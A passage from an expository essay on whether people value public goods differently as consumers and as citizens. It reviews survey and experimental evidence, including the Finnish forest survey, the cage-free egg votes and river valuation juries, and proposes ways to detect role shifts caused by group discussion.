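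One group of 800 people received the consumer version, which was about their own welfare and willingness to pay. Another 800 received the citizen version, which brought in society's welfare and asked for a vote. The remaining 800 received the citizen version with added estimates of how development would benefit forestry jobs and income and how much it might hurt tourism. About 58 per cent of the 2,400 replied.

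| | Consumer version | Citizen version | Citizen version with economic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to the tax first offered | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| No | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| Don't know, or wouldn't vote | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| Would pay nothing | 45% | 24% | 28% |
| Mean willingness to pay (euros a year) | 41.7 | 87.3 | 101.3 |
| Median willingness to pay (euros a year) | 8.1 | 68.1 | 72.5 |

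The top three rows count everyone who answered the question. The other rows exclude people who said they didn't know and people who refused for reasons the researchers classed as protests, such as the belief that money can't measure the benefits of conservation.

A change of wording more than doubled the mean, and it multiplied the median by more than eight. The two figures differ so much because of the people who would pay nothing. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä fitted a curve for the share of people willing to pay at least A euros:

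share = 1 / (1 + exp(βA − α))

Here α sets how many people would pay anything at all, and β sets how fast support falls as the tax rises. In the consumer version, α is 0.15 and β, converted into euros, is about 0.0185. Even at a tax of zero, the formula gives only 54 per cent support. The median, the tax at which support falls to half, is α/β, or about 8 euros. In the citizen version, α is 1.06, so support starts at 74 per cent and falls to half at a tax of 68 euros.

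The mean, ln(1 + exp(α)) / β, depends on the people willing to pay a lot as well as on those near the middle. Dividing each mean by the share of people who would pay something gives roughly 78 euros in the consumer version and 118 in the citizen version. So the citizen wording increased both the share of people willing to pay and the average amount they would pay.

The wording also changed how people refused to answer. Protests made up 14 per cent of all responses to the consumer version but under 5 per cent of responses to either citizen version. Sagoff would presumably have expected this, since he thought people balk when a researcher asks them to price a public matter as if they were shopping. But more people answered "don't know" in the citizen versions, and Ovaskainen and Kniivilä suggest that voting on behalf of a community is harder than judging what is good for oneself. Because different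 numbers of people dropped out of each version, the groups used to calculate the averages are no longer strictly random. The rise in yes answers from 20 to 36 per cent doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated from all respondents.

A more awkward difficulty is that the citizen versions asked people to think of society and also replaced a question about paying with one about voting. Either change might have produced much of the effect. Blamey's thesis, *Citizens, consumers and contingent valuation*, gives some reason to suspect the voting question. He surveyed a random sample of Australian adults by mail and found that answers to referendum scenarios reflected citizen considerations more than answers to trust fund scenarios did. He also wrote a referendum scenario to reduce the influence of some of those considerations, but it had only minimal success. Separating the two changes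 in Finland would have required one version that asked people to vote purely in their own interest and another that asked them to pay for society's sake.

The Finnish respondents also failed to keep to the role they had been given. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä repeated the variable test from the Australian forest study within each version. Respondents with higher incomes were more likely to accept the tax in the consumer version, as expected, but also in the citizen versions. People who thought conservation necessary, or wanted public decisions to focus more on the environment, were more likely to accept it in the citizen versions, but also in the consumer version, where they were told to consider only themselves. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä read this as a mixture of considerations in every version. The weakness of the variable test applies here too, since a nature lover may get private pleasure from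 a national park. Still, the results are better evidence that a cue moves people towards a role than that it puts them fully into one.

The extra economic information had no detectable effect. The mean was higher with it, 101 euros against 87, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People may already have known the arguments from the public debate, skipped that part of the long questionnaire, or decided that gains in timber and losses in tourism roughly cancelled out.

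A later survey by Howley, Hynes and O'Donoghue, reported in *The citizen versus consumer distinction* (2010), also found some evidence that people express different preferences when they take a collective instead of a personal view.

### When everyone says they were a citizen

Miller and colleagues got a quite different result from a choice experiment about fresh water in Canterbury, New Zealand. They gave some respondents choices worded for a consumer and others choices worded for a citizen, then asked everybody which viewpoint they had applied. Most people, including most of those with the consumer version, said they had answered as citizens. The researchers found no statistical evidence that willingness to pay differed between the two groups.

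If the respondents described themselves correctly, the consumer wording mostly failed to make people answer as consumers, and the experiment compared one group of citizens with another. We would then expect equal sums, even if the same people would have given very different answers as consumers. If they described themselves wrongly, many of those given the consumer version may have answered as consumers, and the experiment found that consumers and citizens in Canterbury value fresh water about equally. A researcher would draw opposite lessons from these two cases, and the only evidence for deciding between them is the respondents' own account.

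There are several reasons not to rely heavily on that account. "Citizen" is the more flattering label, and few people like to tell a researcher that they thought only of themselves. The question comes after the choices, so respondents have to reconstruct how they chose, and they may report how they think they should have chosen. A woman who wanted a clean place to swim but also thought of the farmers upstream answered partly as a consumer and partly as a citizen, and a choice between two labels doesn't record the proportions. Someone whose concern for other people is one of her personal wants, as in the altruism argument, may well call herself a citizen because she had other people in mind.

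Economists can instead ask about particular thoughts, such as whether a respondent considered what the scheme would cost her neighbours. That question is a little easier to answer, but it still relies on memory. The answer also doesn't show whether she responded as a citizen or a consumer, because a consumer may notice the neighbours' bills and disregard them.

### Time against safety

The citizen wording in the Finnish survey may simply have made people feel generous with money. Transport researchers have avoided this problem by asking people to trade one public benefit against another. *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2017) reports five choice experiments on travel time and road safety. People sometimes chose a route for themselves as drivers, and sometimes chose between routes or policy options as citizens. As citizens,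 they gave substantially more weight to safety relative to travel time.

An invented example makes it clearer why that is surprising. Suppose 20,000 people drive between two towns every day, making 7.3 million trips a year. The fast road saves each driver five minutes per trip but causes two more deaths a year than the slow one. A driver who takes the fast road accepts an extra risk of death of one in 3.65 million to gain five minutes. A citizen deciding which road the government should build compares two deaths a year with about 608,000 hours of saved time. Both are weighing one life against roughly 304,000 hours, so somebody with a fixed view of that trade should choose the same road in either role.

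Concern for other people's overall welfare doesn't obviously explain a switch, since the other drivers both save the time and bear the risk, so counting them increases the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. But an altruist who cared about strangers' lives and not their travel time would switch, so paternalistic altruism remains a possible explanation. Drivers may also treat a risk of one in several million as zero, or believe that they drive better than average, but neither habit makes much sense for someone reading a forecast of two deaths. *The consumer-citizen duality*, a later paper by Mouter and colleagues, lists ten reasons for the difference.

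*Value of time* (2016) compared what people would give up for faster travel on their own journeys with how they thought the government should trade travel time against tax money. People valued time more highly when answering as citizens. The difference arose because they valued a time saving from government action more than the same saving from their own choice of route, not because they were freer with taxes than with their own wages.

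This matters to transport ministries because economists usually estimate the value of safety and travel time from drivers' choices and then use those values to judge public roads.

### Cookies and cages

All the surveys so far asked about hypothetical payments, so respondents could express concern for the public good without paying for it. Votes and purchases offer a harder test. In 2008 about 64 per cent of Californian voters backed a measure against keeping hens in cages, in a state where most shoppers routinely bought eggs from caged hens. That looks like a large gap between citizens and consumers, but the people who voted for the measure and the people who bought the eggs may not have been the same. A vegan, for example, could vote for the ban and never buy eggs.

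Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, studied the problem in a laboratory with real food and real money. According to Jayson Lusk's account of the experiment, *Why don't we vote like we shop*, participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with conventional eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the conventional cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they had to choose again from the remaining options.

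In the control condition, about 80 per cent of the people who had just chosen a snack made with eggs from caged hens voted to ban such snacks. The researchers compared each person's vote with that person's own purchase, so the sceptic's example of the vegan can't explain this result.

Another possible explanation is that shoppers didn't realise which eggs they were buying. When the researchers made this information clear, the share voting for the ban was still 15 to 20 percentage points above the market share of the cage-free snacks. Paul and colleagues report qualified support for the missing-information explanation, while *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, a thesis on the same experiment, reports no strong support for any of the explanations tested.

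An altruist with a single set of preferences could also have voted to ban conventional cookies and still bought one. Suppose the cage-free cookie costs 50 cents more, and a participant cares a little about hens, but not enough to pay 50 cents to change one cookie. In a group of 50 where 40 people buy the conventional cookie, a ban costs her the same 50 cents but changes 40 cookies, which may well be worth it to her. In a group of five, a ban changes only about four cookies, so she should be less inclined to vote for it. The researchers tested this with groups of roughly five and fifty. The gap between votes and purchases was larger in the small groups, the opposite of what the altruism explanation implies.

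The same result is evidence against the idea that people vote for a ban to express their values because a single vote is unlikely to decide anything. That effect should also be stronger in the group of fifty. Blamey had proposed something similar for valuation surveys, where respondents may think their own questionnaire hardly matters.

After ruling out other explanations, Lusk and his co-authors were left with the possibility that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, which they describe as perhaps not intellectually satisfying. The case for it depends on how complete their list of alternatives was. Everybody also shopped before voting, and having just bought a conventional cookie may have made some people want to compensate with their vote.

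Unlike the surveys, the experiment compared two different decisions rather than two wordings of one, because a vote bound the whole group and a purchase didn't. The consequences were real. Depending on the treatment, between 22 and 43 per cent of people who had bought a cookie before the ban didn't buy one after it.

Citizen answers don't always show stronger support for a public cause than consumer answers do. Lusk's *A vote buy behavior gap* describes a study in which people's private choices suggested stronger preferences about farming practices than their support for a ban did. Some people may be willing to pay extra for a product made in a way they approve of without wanting to make everyone else pay for it, like the keen angler who thought the town should charge less than he would pay himself.

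### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from how much the compared groups differed. The Finnish questionnaire changed both whose welfare to consider and how to answer, and many people responded to these changes. In Canterbury, most people believed they had taken the same role whatever their version said. In Maryland, nobody received a role before voting on the tax, and the researchers compared 36 people with a group that must have included public-spirited people as well.

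The effect of wording also seems to depend on the good being valued. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä cite an experiment by Ajzen, Brown and Rosenthal (1996) in which a cue towards altruism raised willingness to pay for a public good when the good had little personal relevance. The protected land in Ilomantsi may have had little personal relevance for much of the province, since 45 per cent of those who got the consumer version would pay nothing. People asked about a river in their own town may already give a fairly high consumer answer, which leaves less room for a cue to raise it.

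Comparing averages can also hide a change of role. In the trout village, the consumers' answers average 10 euros, and every citizen who shares responsibility says 10, so the average stays the same although every answer changes. This happens whenever a euro matters equally to everyone and everyone's welfare counts equally, because the citizen's answer is then the village's total gain divided by the number of villagers, which is the average of the consumers' answers. A survey that compared only mean willingness to pay would find that the wording had no effect, even though the median would rise from 0 to 10.

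The Finnish median rose much more steeply than the mean, but the mean still more than doubled, so this simple case can't be the whole explanation there. The questionnaire's wording may be one reason. People read what the tax would cost them personally and, in the citizen versions, were also asked to consider society. Someone who took this literally might answer like Nyborg's citizen with sole responsibility, and so offer more than someone who remembered that her neighbours would pay too. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä thought people would understand from the mention of a tax that the cost was shared, but they also recommended that future surveys state explicitly how costs are shared and ask respondents directly about their motives.

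The size of the effect depends so much on the topic and the exact words that a researcher running a valuation workshop can't use the Finnish doubling as a benchmark. If the facilitator asks what would be right for the town, the researcher needs a comparison group that answers the same question about the same river without discussing it with anyone first.

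## How discussion could change the role, and how to detect it

If households that discussed the river offer to pay more than a comparison group that didn't, the researcher knows that the discussion had an effect, but not what kind. In a valuation workshop, people sit in a public meeting, explain themselves to strangers, learn about sewage and about each other, try out someone else's way of looking at the question, and notice what the rest of the group thinks. Any of these could change an answer, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

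### Arriving at a public meeting

The change in role may begin before anybody speaks. In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) starts from preferences that seem too nasty for a society to count, such as a sadist's wish to see someone suffer. A society can launder people's preferences by leaving these out. Goodin thinks people also do some of this laundering themselves when they have to decide something together, by putting forward the preferences that suit a citizen and keeping back the ones that concern only themselves.

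He gives two reasons. First, someone who thinks of herself as a citizen will feel some pull to act like one when the occasion calls for it. Second, a single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains very little by voting selfishly but still gets the satisfaction of voting for what she thinks is right. The group-size result in the cookie experiment counts against the second reason.

Goodin cites anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and the observers reported that community-oriented values became more important as the decision went on. On Goodin's account, people in such meetings already had both private and community-oriented preferences and switched which ones they applied, rather than discovering that they had misjudged their own interests. The Thai evidence can't establish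 this role shift, because the villagers presumably also heard arguments and learned facts before they voted.

If the setting alone causes the change, it should appear without any discussion. To test this, a researcher could invite some households to the town hall, seat them round a table, have a councillor welcome them as representatives of the town, and hand out the questionnaire before they talk. Their answers should be close to those of the groups that talked. The kind of setting should matter too. Lo (2013), in *Agreeing to pay under value disagreement*, contrasts market stall designs, which encourage participants to choose as consumers, with designs that favour a citizen's view. If the setting is what counts, then after two evenings of talk about the same river, participants should give sums as consumers at a market stall and as citizens in a value jury.

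### Giving reasons

Participants also have to explain their views to people who don't share their interests. In *The Market and the Forum*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1986) sets out an argument he takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which begins with the claim that some reasons can't be used in a public debate. The keen angler can't tell the meeting that the town should restock the river because he would enjoy it. He has to give a reason that could persuade a neighbour who doesn't fish, for instance that the trout would bring visitors to the cafés.

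He might say this without believing it, so the argument also needs the psychological claim that people can't keep feigning concern for the common good without eventually coming to care about it. Elster compares this to Pascal's advice to people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't, which was to behave as believers do, and belief would follow.

The rule against giving selfish reasons affects what people say immediately, but any change in what they want takes longer. After one evening, the angler may talk like a citizen but still give the sum he would choose as a consumer in his sealed answer. After several meetings, sealed answers should change too, and more for people who had to argue for the scheme than for people who only listened.

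The most obvious explanation for the change is that people may adjust their thoughts to match what they have said, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. Elster doubts that a preference formed this way is really the person's own, and would rather credit the arguments themselves: "By speaking with the voice of reason, one is also exposing oneself to reason." A researcher would see the same sums in either case, but a council might reasonably give less weight to a view that someone holds only because she had already said it aloud.

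Elster is largely sympathetic to this view of politics but raises seven objections. One is that people can keep a selfish aim and find public arguments for it. There are usually several ways to serve the general interest, and each gives some group an extra benefit. The anglers could come to believe that the town's economy depends on restocking the river, not on repairing the bridge. Elster attributes such beliefs to wishful thinking rather than lying.

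A researcher could look for this change in role by comparing anglers with everyone else. If giving reasons leads people to answer as citizens, the two groups should name more similar sums after the discussion, because an impartial citizen's answer doesn't depend on whether they fish. If the anglers have only found better arguments, the gap between the groups will remain.

Giving reasons may not make people answer as citizens. In *Beyond rationality, towards reasonableness*, Bartkowski and Lienhoop (2016) base their case for deliberative monetary valuation on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between rationality, which is reasoning with oneself, and reasonableness, which is reasoning with others. They argue that discussion encourages reasonableness and helps people get beyond the consumer's perspective. But they also follow Sen in holding that a self-interested reason can survive impartial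 scrutiny. For example, a mother could defend a consumer's answer by saying "My children swim there", a reason any neighbour can accept, so she would have no need to change her answer.

Bartkowski and Lienhoop don't want to require groups to agree on one sum, since reasonable people may still disagree. They prefer participants to state their own willingness to pay after the discussion, and they see it as an advantage that these sums reflect both individual and social preferences. But this mixture makes it hard for researchers to tell what the sums measure.

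They also suspect, from running such workshops, that participants don't always separate what they would choose now from what they would choose if circumstances were different. The river family might pay 10 euros a year if it doesn't trust the council to spend the money on the river, and 20 if it does. If the discussion leads the family to imagine a council it trusts, its answer will double, although it is still thinking only of its own walks. Bartkowski and Lienhoop suggest asking for both sums in separate rounds, but worry that this would ask too much of participants.

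### Learning facts and other people's circumstances

Participants also learn things, and *The Deliberative Value Formation model* (Kenter, Reed and Fazey, 2016) describes in detail how that could change a valuation. In the model, a person starts with general principles and aims in life, such as fairness, security or enjoyment. The paper calls these transcendental values because they aren't tied to any particular situation. From these she forms contextual values, which are opinions about how much particular things, such as a clean river, matter. She then expresses those opinions in an indicator, such as a sum of money or a ranking.

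A person's beliefs and sense of obligation affect whether her principles lead her to donate. Someone who cares deeply about nature may refuse to donate to protect a species because she doesn't believe it is in danger or because she thinks protecting it is someone else's job. If she learns that the species will probably die out within ten years, she may give 50 euros, even though her principles haven't changed.

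In a group discussion, an engineer can change what participants believe about the river, and a neighbour's story can remind them of a principle they hold but had never connected with the sewage works. Kenter and colleagues think a short workshop is much less likely to change the principles themselves. So someone whose answer changes in an afternoon has probably acquired a new belief or begun to apply a principle she already had.

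A researcher can detect learning by asking one question about a person's own life and another about the town. If the family hears that the council would close the path, the clean river becomes worth more to the family itself. If it hears that a third of the town's households are behind with their bills, its walks are worth as much as before, but it may think the right tax is lower. Someone who changed role without learning anything would answer both questions as before and change only her answer to an unframed question.

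Kenter and colleagues list nine influences on the effects of discussion, including who is in the group, how long it meets, how much new information it receives and who has the most power in it. They treat how the workshop is designed and run as influencing all the others. They also list nine possible outcomes. One includes a shift from "consumer" to "citizen" values, which they distinguish from a better understanding of the issue and from a wish to please. A sum of money given as an answer could reflect any of the three.

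In one workshop template, the organisers choose the role by asking participants, towards the end, to consider either what they should do to maximise their own welfare or "what ought to happen?" Organisers who choose the second question still need a comparison group that hasn't discussed it.

### Trying out another perspective

Opinions may also change when nobody learns a new fact. Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot (2025), in *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens*, build a mathematical model of how this could happen. They assume that people can't always consider an issue from two perspectives at once, just as someone looking at a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit sees only one animal at a time. A person who takes a new perspective has to form an opinion from it, which can disturb the opinion she already had. The mathematics comes from quantum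 mechanics, where measuring one property of a particle can disturb another, but the model doesn't assume that opinions have a quantum physical basis.

In their example, Alice and Bob must vote on a scheme that would give each person a carbon budget. Alice asks whether the scheme would cut emissions, thinks it would, and supports it. Bob asks what it would do to personal freedom, and opposes it. Let x be the probability that someone who is favourable from one perspective stays favourable after switching to the other. In the simplest version of the model, x is also the probability that an unfavourable opinion stays unfavourable.

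Now Bob considers Alice's question. He comes to think that the scheme would work with probability 1 − x, and that it wouldn't with probability x. He then returns to his own question about freedom. If he was favourable on emissions, he becomes favourable on freedom with probability x, and if he was unfavourable on emissions, he becomes favourable on freedom with probability 1 − x. His overall chance of ending up in favour is

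(1 − x) · x + x · (1 − x) = 2x(1 − x)

Bob changes his mind in a round with probability 2x(1 − x). If the two perspectives are unrelated, x is 0.5 and this probability is 1/2. If he doesn't change his mind, Alice considers his question and also changes her mind half the time, so they agree after two rounds with probability 3/4. If x is 0.9, Bob's chance of changing his mind in a round falls to 0.18, and if he and Alice share the same perspective, it is zero. Discussion can also create disagreement between two people who already agree, with the same probability of 2x(1 − x).

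Bob tries out Alice's perspective but votes from his own. Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot assume that everybody does this, because a person can only judge what the options are worth to her from her own perspective. If the two perspectives were the consumer's and the citizen's, someone could consider what is right for the town, return to what the river does for her own life, and then answer differently about it. Her answer would have changed without new facts or a change of role. A researcher who attributed every change that information couldn't explain to role shift would be wrong about her.

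The facilitator has a lot of influence in this model because he decides who tries out which perspective. In one example, 80 citizens support a proposal and 75 oppose it. A facilitator who wants the largest possible majority does best by working on 60 of the supporters. He can expect half of them to change sides, leaving 105 people opposed. If he worked on the largest group of opponents instead, he could expect only 100 in favour. So which way a group moves may depend on how the facilitator ran the meeting.

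Lambert-Mogiliansky and Frérot present no data from real discussions, though they are planning an experiment. They acknowledge that an ordinary model with random jumps between opinions could give the same results, but they would consider such a model arbitrary.

### Going along with the group

People may also simply move towards what the others seem to think. Elster points out that a secret ballot only partly prevents this. It lets people vote for what they really want, but that may change when they see which way the majority is leaning, and the majority may consist of people who changed in the same way. He says he would tend to trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it. Kenter and colleagues add that participants may adapt to a dominant speaker, or to what they think the organisers want, and that people who feel threatened may instead hold more firmly to their own views.

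Conformity draws people towards the view of their own group. A group whose most confident speaker is an angler may settle near 80 euros, while one whose most confident speaker is the treasurer of the pensioners' club may settle near 15. Answers then vary less within groups and more between them. If people are instead taking up the citizen's role, all the groups should move in roughly the same direction, towards what people in the town think is right.

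Conformity also makes averages less reliable. Elster notes that random errors may partly cancel out when people choose separately, while a group can talk all its members into the same error. If members influence each other strongly, three groups of ten are closer to three independent observations than to thirty, so a standard error calculated as if all thirty people had answered independently will be too small.

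Someone who wants to look generous might write a larger sum whichever question she gets, if she expects other people to see it. She would probably write a smaller one in a sealed envelope, or on a questionnaire sent to her home three months later. But a lower sum three months later doesn't prove that she was pretending, because she has also left the setting that may have made her think as a citizen.

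### Why steadier answers settle nothing

Researchers can easily measure whether answers become steadier. Suppose they ask households the unframed river question twice, two weeks apart, before a workshop, and twice again after it. They measure reliability before and after the workshop as the correlation between the two rounds of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean households kept exactly the same relative positions, and 0 would mean the first answers didn't help predict the second. In this example, reliability rises from 0.60 to 0.85.

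Stabilisation would make answers more consistent after discussion, because people who have thought about a question answer it less hastily. Role shift would too, because people who have argued for a position in front of others remember their reasons. Some of the earlier inconsistency may also have come from changes of role. For example, a household might answer 20 euros when it thinks of its own walks, then 60 on a second occasion when it thinks of the town. If the workshop leads it to answer as a citizen both times, its answers will become consistent because it is answering the same question each time.

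In the model of Alice and Bob, someone who has formed an opinion from her own perspective will reach the same opinion each time she asks herself the question again. If the two perspectives are unrelated, her opinion after a round of discussion is just as repeatable but unrelated to the one she held before.

It is more useful to know how closely people's later answers follow their earlier ones. Noise weakens this correlation even if nobody changes their mind, and researchers commonly correct for it with a standard formula:

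true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability before × reliability after)

The formula treats each answer as an underlying answer plus random noise. If the noise before the workshop is unrelated to the noise after it, the noise increases the variance of both sets of answers but not their covariance, so the observed correlation is too low. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the underlying answers, and dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for the noise.

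With reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.85, the square root of their product is about 0.71. If the workshop changed only the amount of noise, the earlier and later answers should correlate at about that level. If the researchers observe 0.45 instead, the estimated true correlation is 0.45 divided by 0.71, or about 0.63. Some households must have changed position relative to others, which a reduction in noise can't explain.

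The correction can't show why people's answers changed. The true correlation would fall if a family honestly changed its mind about its own walks after learning that the council would close the path, but it would also fall if someone adopted her neighbour's opinion.

A high true correlation doesn't rule out role shift either. When the five households in the earlier example began answering for the town, each kept its relative position, so the correlation between their two sets of answers is 1.

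The estimate is also imprecise when few people take part. With 50 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.20 to 0.65. Correcting for unreliability widens it to about 0.27 to 0.91, even before allowing for error in the reliabilities. If people remembered what they had said two weeks earlier, the measured reliabilities are too high and the corrected correlation is too low. For example, if the reliability before the workshop was really 0.45, the same data give an estimated true correlation of about 0.73.

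### Three questions, with and without discussion

A stronger design would put different questions to different people. A researcher recruits 600 households and assigns half of them at random to discuss the river in groups of ten, while the rest answer without discussing it. Each person then receives one of three questions, also at random, and answers it in private:

- Considering only your own household, what is the highest yearly tax you would pay for a clean river?
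- Considering everyone in the town, what is the highest yearly tax that would be right for a clean river?
- What is the highest yearly tax you would accept for a clean river?

All three forms explain that every household would pay the same tax, so that nobody imagines paying alone. Nobody sees more than one question, because comparing questions would reveal that there are two roles. For the same reason, the facilitators don't know the questions and don't ask the groups to agree on a sum.

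The invented figures below show what the researcher might find. They assume that, without discussion, a fifth of the people who get the unframed question would answer as citizens and the rest as consumers.

| | Own household (average, euros) | Whole town (average, euros) | Unframed (average, euros) | Spread of the own-household and whole-town answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 20 | 60 | 28 | 15 |
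| Discussion reduces noise | 20 | 60 | 28 | 10 |
| Discussion teaches people about the river | 30 | 70 | 38 | 15 |
| Discussion shifts people's role | 20 | 60 | 52 | 15 |

The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average. If discussion only reduces noise, the answers to each question move closer together without changing the averages. If people learn something about the river, the answers to the first two questions change, and so do the unframed answers. If people shift role, the first two averages stay the same and the unframed average moves towards the figure for the whole town. Stabilisation in the broad sense also includes correcting a misunderstanding that everybody shares, which this design would record as learning.

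The researcher can express the position of the unframed answers as a share:

share = (unframed − own household) / (whole town − own household)

Without discussion, the share is 8/40, or 20 per cent. If people learn about the river, all three averages rise by 10 euros but the share stays at 20 per cent. If they shift role, it rises to 32/40, or 80 per cent. Real results would probably combine these patterns, and the share would help to separate them.

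The spread of the unframed answers is a poorer guide to a role shift, because it could rise if the shift is partial and fall if it is complete. With these figures, it is about 22 euros when a fifth of people answer as citizens, 25 when half do, and 15 when everybody does.

The calculation depends on people following the instructions, and the Finnish survey suggests that they follow them only partly. After a long discussion about the town, people may find it harder to consider only their own household. Their answers to the first question would then rise, and the researcher might mistake this for learning. A short factual quiz would help to check this, since people who have learned about the river should score better. It would also help to ask, as before, whether the tax they named would leave their household worse off.

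The design can't distinguish someone who has started answering as a citizen from someone who has become more altruistic. Discussion may make people care more about the swimmers and count the swimmers' pleasure among their own wants. They would then raise their answers to the unframed question but leave the swimmers out when told to consider only their own household, so the share would rise just as if they had changed role. Separating these explanations would require several choices from each person, as in the test for circular preferences.

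The share is also useless if the first two averages are nearly equal, as in the trout village. The researcher would then have to compare how many people give each answer.

To find out whether the setting or the talk caused a role shift, the researcher could add a third condition, in which people attend the welcome at the town hall and answer without discussion. This would bring the total to 900 households, 100 for each question in each condition. The standard error of the difference between two unframed averages would still be about 3 euros, and larger if group members influenced each other. If discussion raised the share of people answering as citizens from 20 to 35 per cent, the unframed average would rise by 6 euros, which the researcher could only just detect.

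## What experiments with group discussion have found

Researchers who ask groups to value a public good have mostly wanted a better figure for willingness to pay, and few have set out to learn whether discussion changes whether people answer as citizens or as consumers. Their experiments are also much smaller than the imagined one with 600 households. We can still check them for the three signs that the imagined experiment would reveal: answers that lie closer together, framed answers that move, and unframed answers that move towards the citizen's figure.

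### Choosing alone and choosing together

People who join a citizens' jury usually experience two changes at once. They decide in a group, and they are asked about the community instead of their own household. In *Choice modeling at the "market stall"*, Álvarez-Farizo, Hanley and colleagues (2007) examined both changes through valuation workshops about the Water Framework Directive, a major reform of European Union water law. The workshops combined a choice experiment with a procedure similar to a citizens' jury. The study looked at choices made alone and in a group, and at choices based on people's own well-being and on collective criteria.

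Moving from individual to collective choice changed people's values and preferences, and the change depended on their interests. Less noise alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. A change of role could produce it, since the angler and his neighbour in the trout village moved in opposite directions, but so could learning, because a new fact about trout matters more to people who fish. It would help to know whether people with different interests ended up closer together.

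An earlier experiment by two of the same economists shows how the steps can be hard to separate. *Improving the Process of Valuing Non-Market Benefits* (Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley, 2006) also found that moving from individual to collective choice changed values and preferences. *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice* (Spash, 2007), a critical review of such experiments, describes the procedure. After an ordinary survey, the economists selected two groups of twelve, who met three times at intervals of three or four days. In the first session, each person chose from a self-interested perspective. In the second, the groups discussed what would be good and fair for the river and the economy, and each person then chose separately and in confidence on behalf of the community, including future generations. In the third, each group chose together by majority vote, on condition of "not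 making any jury member unhappy".

Choices in the second and third sessions did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the earlier ones. In the third session, restoring the river's ecology to the highest level became the top priority, although it had ranked fifth when people chose for themselves. Cost had no detectable influence in the second session, so the economists couldn't estimate what people would pay. People who are thinking about future generations may really care less about a bill, but 24 participants are also too few to measure a small effect of cost.

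Once people were choosing for the community, it made little difference whether they chose privately or by vote. The larger change came between the first and second sessions, when the researchers changed the question and also had the groups discuss fairness. Everyone who answered the community question had first taken part in that discussion. In the Finnish survey, new wording more than doubled the mean without any discussion, so the question alone could account for much of the change between sessions.

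### The river Cidacos

Alvarez-Farízo and Barberán Ortí (2006), in *Preferencias expresadas sobre la Directiva Marco del Agua*, studied the Cidacos, a river in Navarra in northern Spain that runs very low in summer, with two juries of twelve people from the neighbouring province of Zaragoza. In the first session the jurors heard about the river's problems and the proposed remedies, then filled in a questionnaire individually and anonymously, considering only their own interests. They then debated, and the organisers urged them to discuss the plan with family and friends. In the second session, four days later, the jurors asked more questions, debated again and filled in the same questionnaire. In the third session the organisers asked them to choose as citizens, with the common interest in mind, and to debate until they agreed.

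This experiment asked people the same consumer question in two sessions, with discussion in between, which the other experiment did not do. Each card offered two plans for the river and the option of doing nothing. The plans differed in wildlife habitat, the state of the banks and surroundings, the reliability of the water supply, and the cost, which the researchers described as a permanent rise of 1 to 15 euros in the monthly shopping bill. People in pilot meetings had rejected paying through a tax or a donation to a fund.

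| Willingness to pay (euros a month) | Session 1: own interest, before debate | Session 2: own interest, after debate | Session 3: group choice as citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better habitat | 6.19 | 8.63 | 7.85 |
| Better surroundings | 4.87 | 7.12 | 6.20 |
| Reliable water supply | 5.96 | 6.58 | 5.69 |

Between the first two sessions, the value of a better habitat seemed to rise by almost 40 per cent. The researchers calculated this value by dividing the weight participants gave to the habitat by the weight they gave to a euro. The habitat's weight rose by only 9 per cent, while the euro's weight fell by about a fifth and no longer differed significantly from zero. Most of the increase therefore comes from dividing by a small and uncertain number.

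Alvarez-Farízo and Barberán Ortí concluded that preferences did not change significantly over the three sessions, even when the jurors moved to collective choice. Their evidence is weak. In the last session, two juries answered eight cards each, giving 16 choices, compared with 192 from the 24 individuals in each earlier session. With a twelfth of the data, the last session's standard errors should be roughly three and a half times as large as the first session's, but the published estimates for the two sessions are about equally precise. The difference between the first and third sessions was also close to significant, with a test statistic of 7.24 against a threshold of 7.82.

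The difference between the sessions can still matter to a government even though it is not statistically significant. The values of the three features add up to about 204 euros a year in the first session and 237 in the third. The researchers quote an official estimate that the measures would cost 60 to 76 euros per inhabitant per year. If one shopping bill feeds three people, that is 180 to 228 euros, so at the top of the range the measures would cost more than the consumers' total but less than the citizens' total.

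The two researchers had a different explanation for the lack of change. They suspected that the jurors had answered as responsible citizens from the start, although the instructions told them to follow their own interests. When the jurors were asked about their motives, 71 per cent of the answers were that everyone benefited and 25 per cent concerned the effects on nature. The same problem arose with the Canterbury respondents who received a consumer's question but said they had answered as citizens. If the Spanish jurors did ignore the instruction, the first session gives no consumer answers to compare with the third, so the experiment can't show whether discussion moves people out of the consumer role.

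In the first two sessions, jurors' answers varied with their personal stakes. Those with links to farming were less willing to support the plan, and richer jurors were more willing. Neither pattern was significant in the third session. That would fit a change of role from consumer to citizen, but when a jury has to agree on a single choice, one member's income is unlikely to have a visible effect, whatever role he takes.

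The jurors' beliefs changed more clearly than their valuations. Between the first and last sessions, their confidence in the plan's consequences rose from 2.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and their average rating of the river's ecological problems rose from 4.2 to 4.8. The jurors were an unusual group, because the researchers had telephoned the volunteers beforehand and excluded those who put one feature of the river above everything else. Those people may have been the most likely to treat the river as a matter of principle.

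### Private sums, before and after

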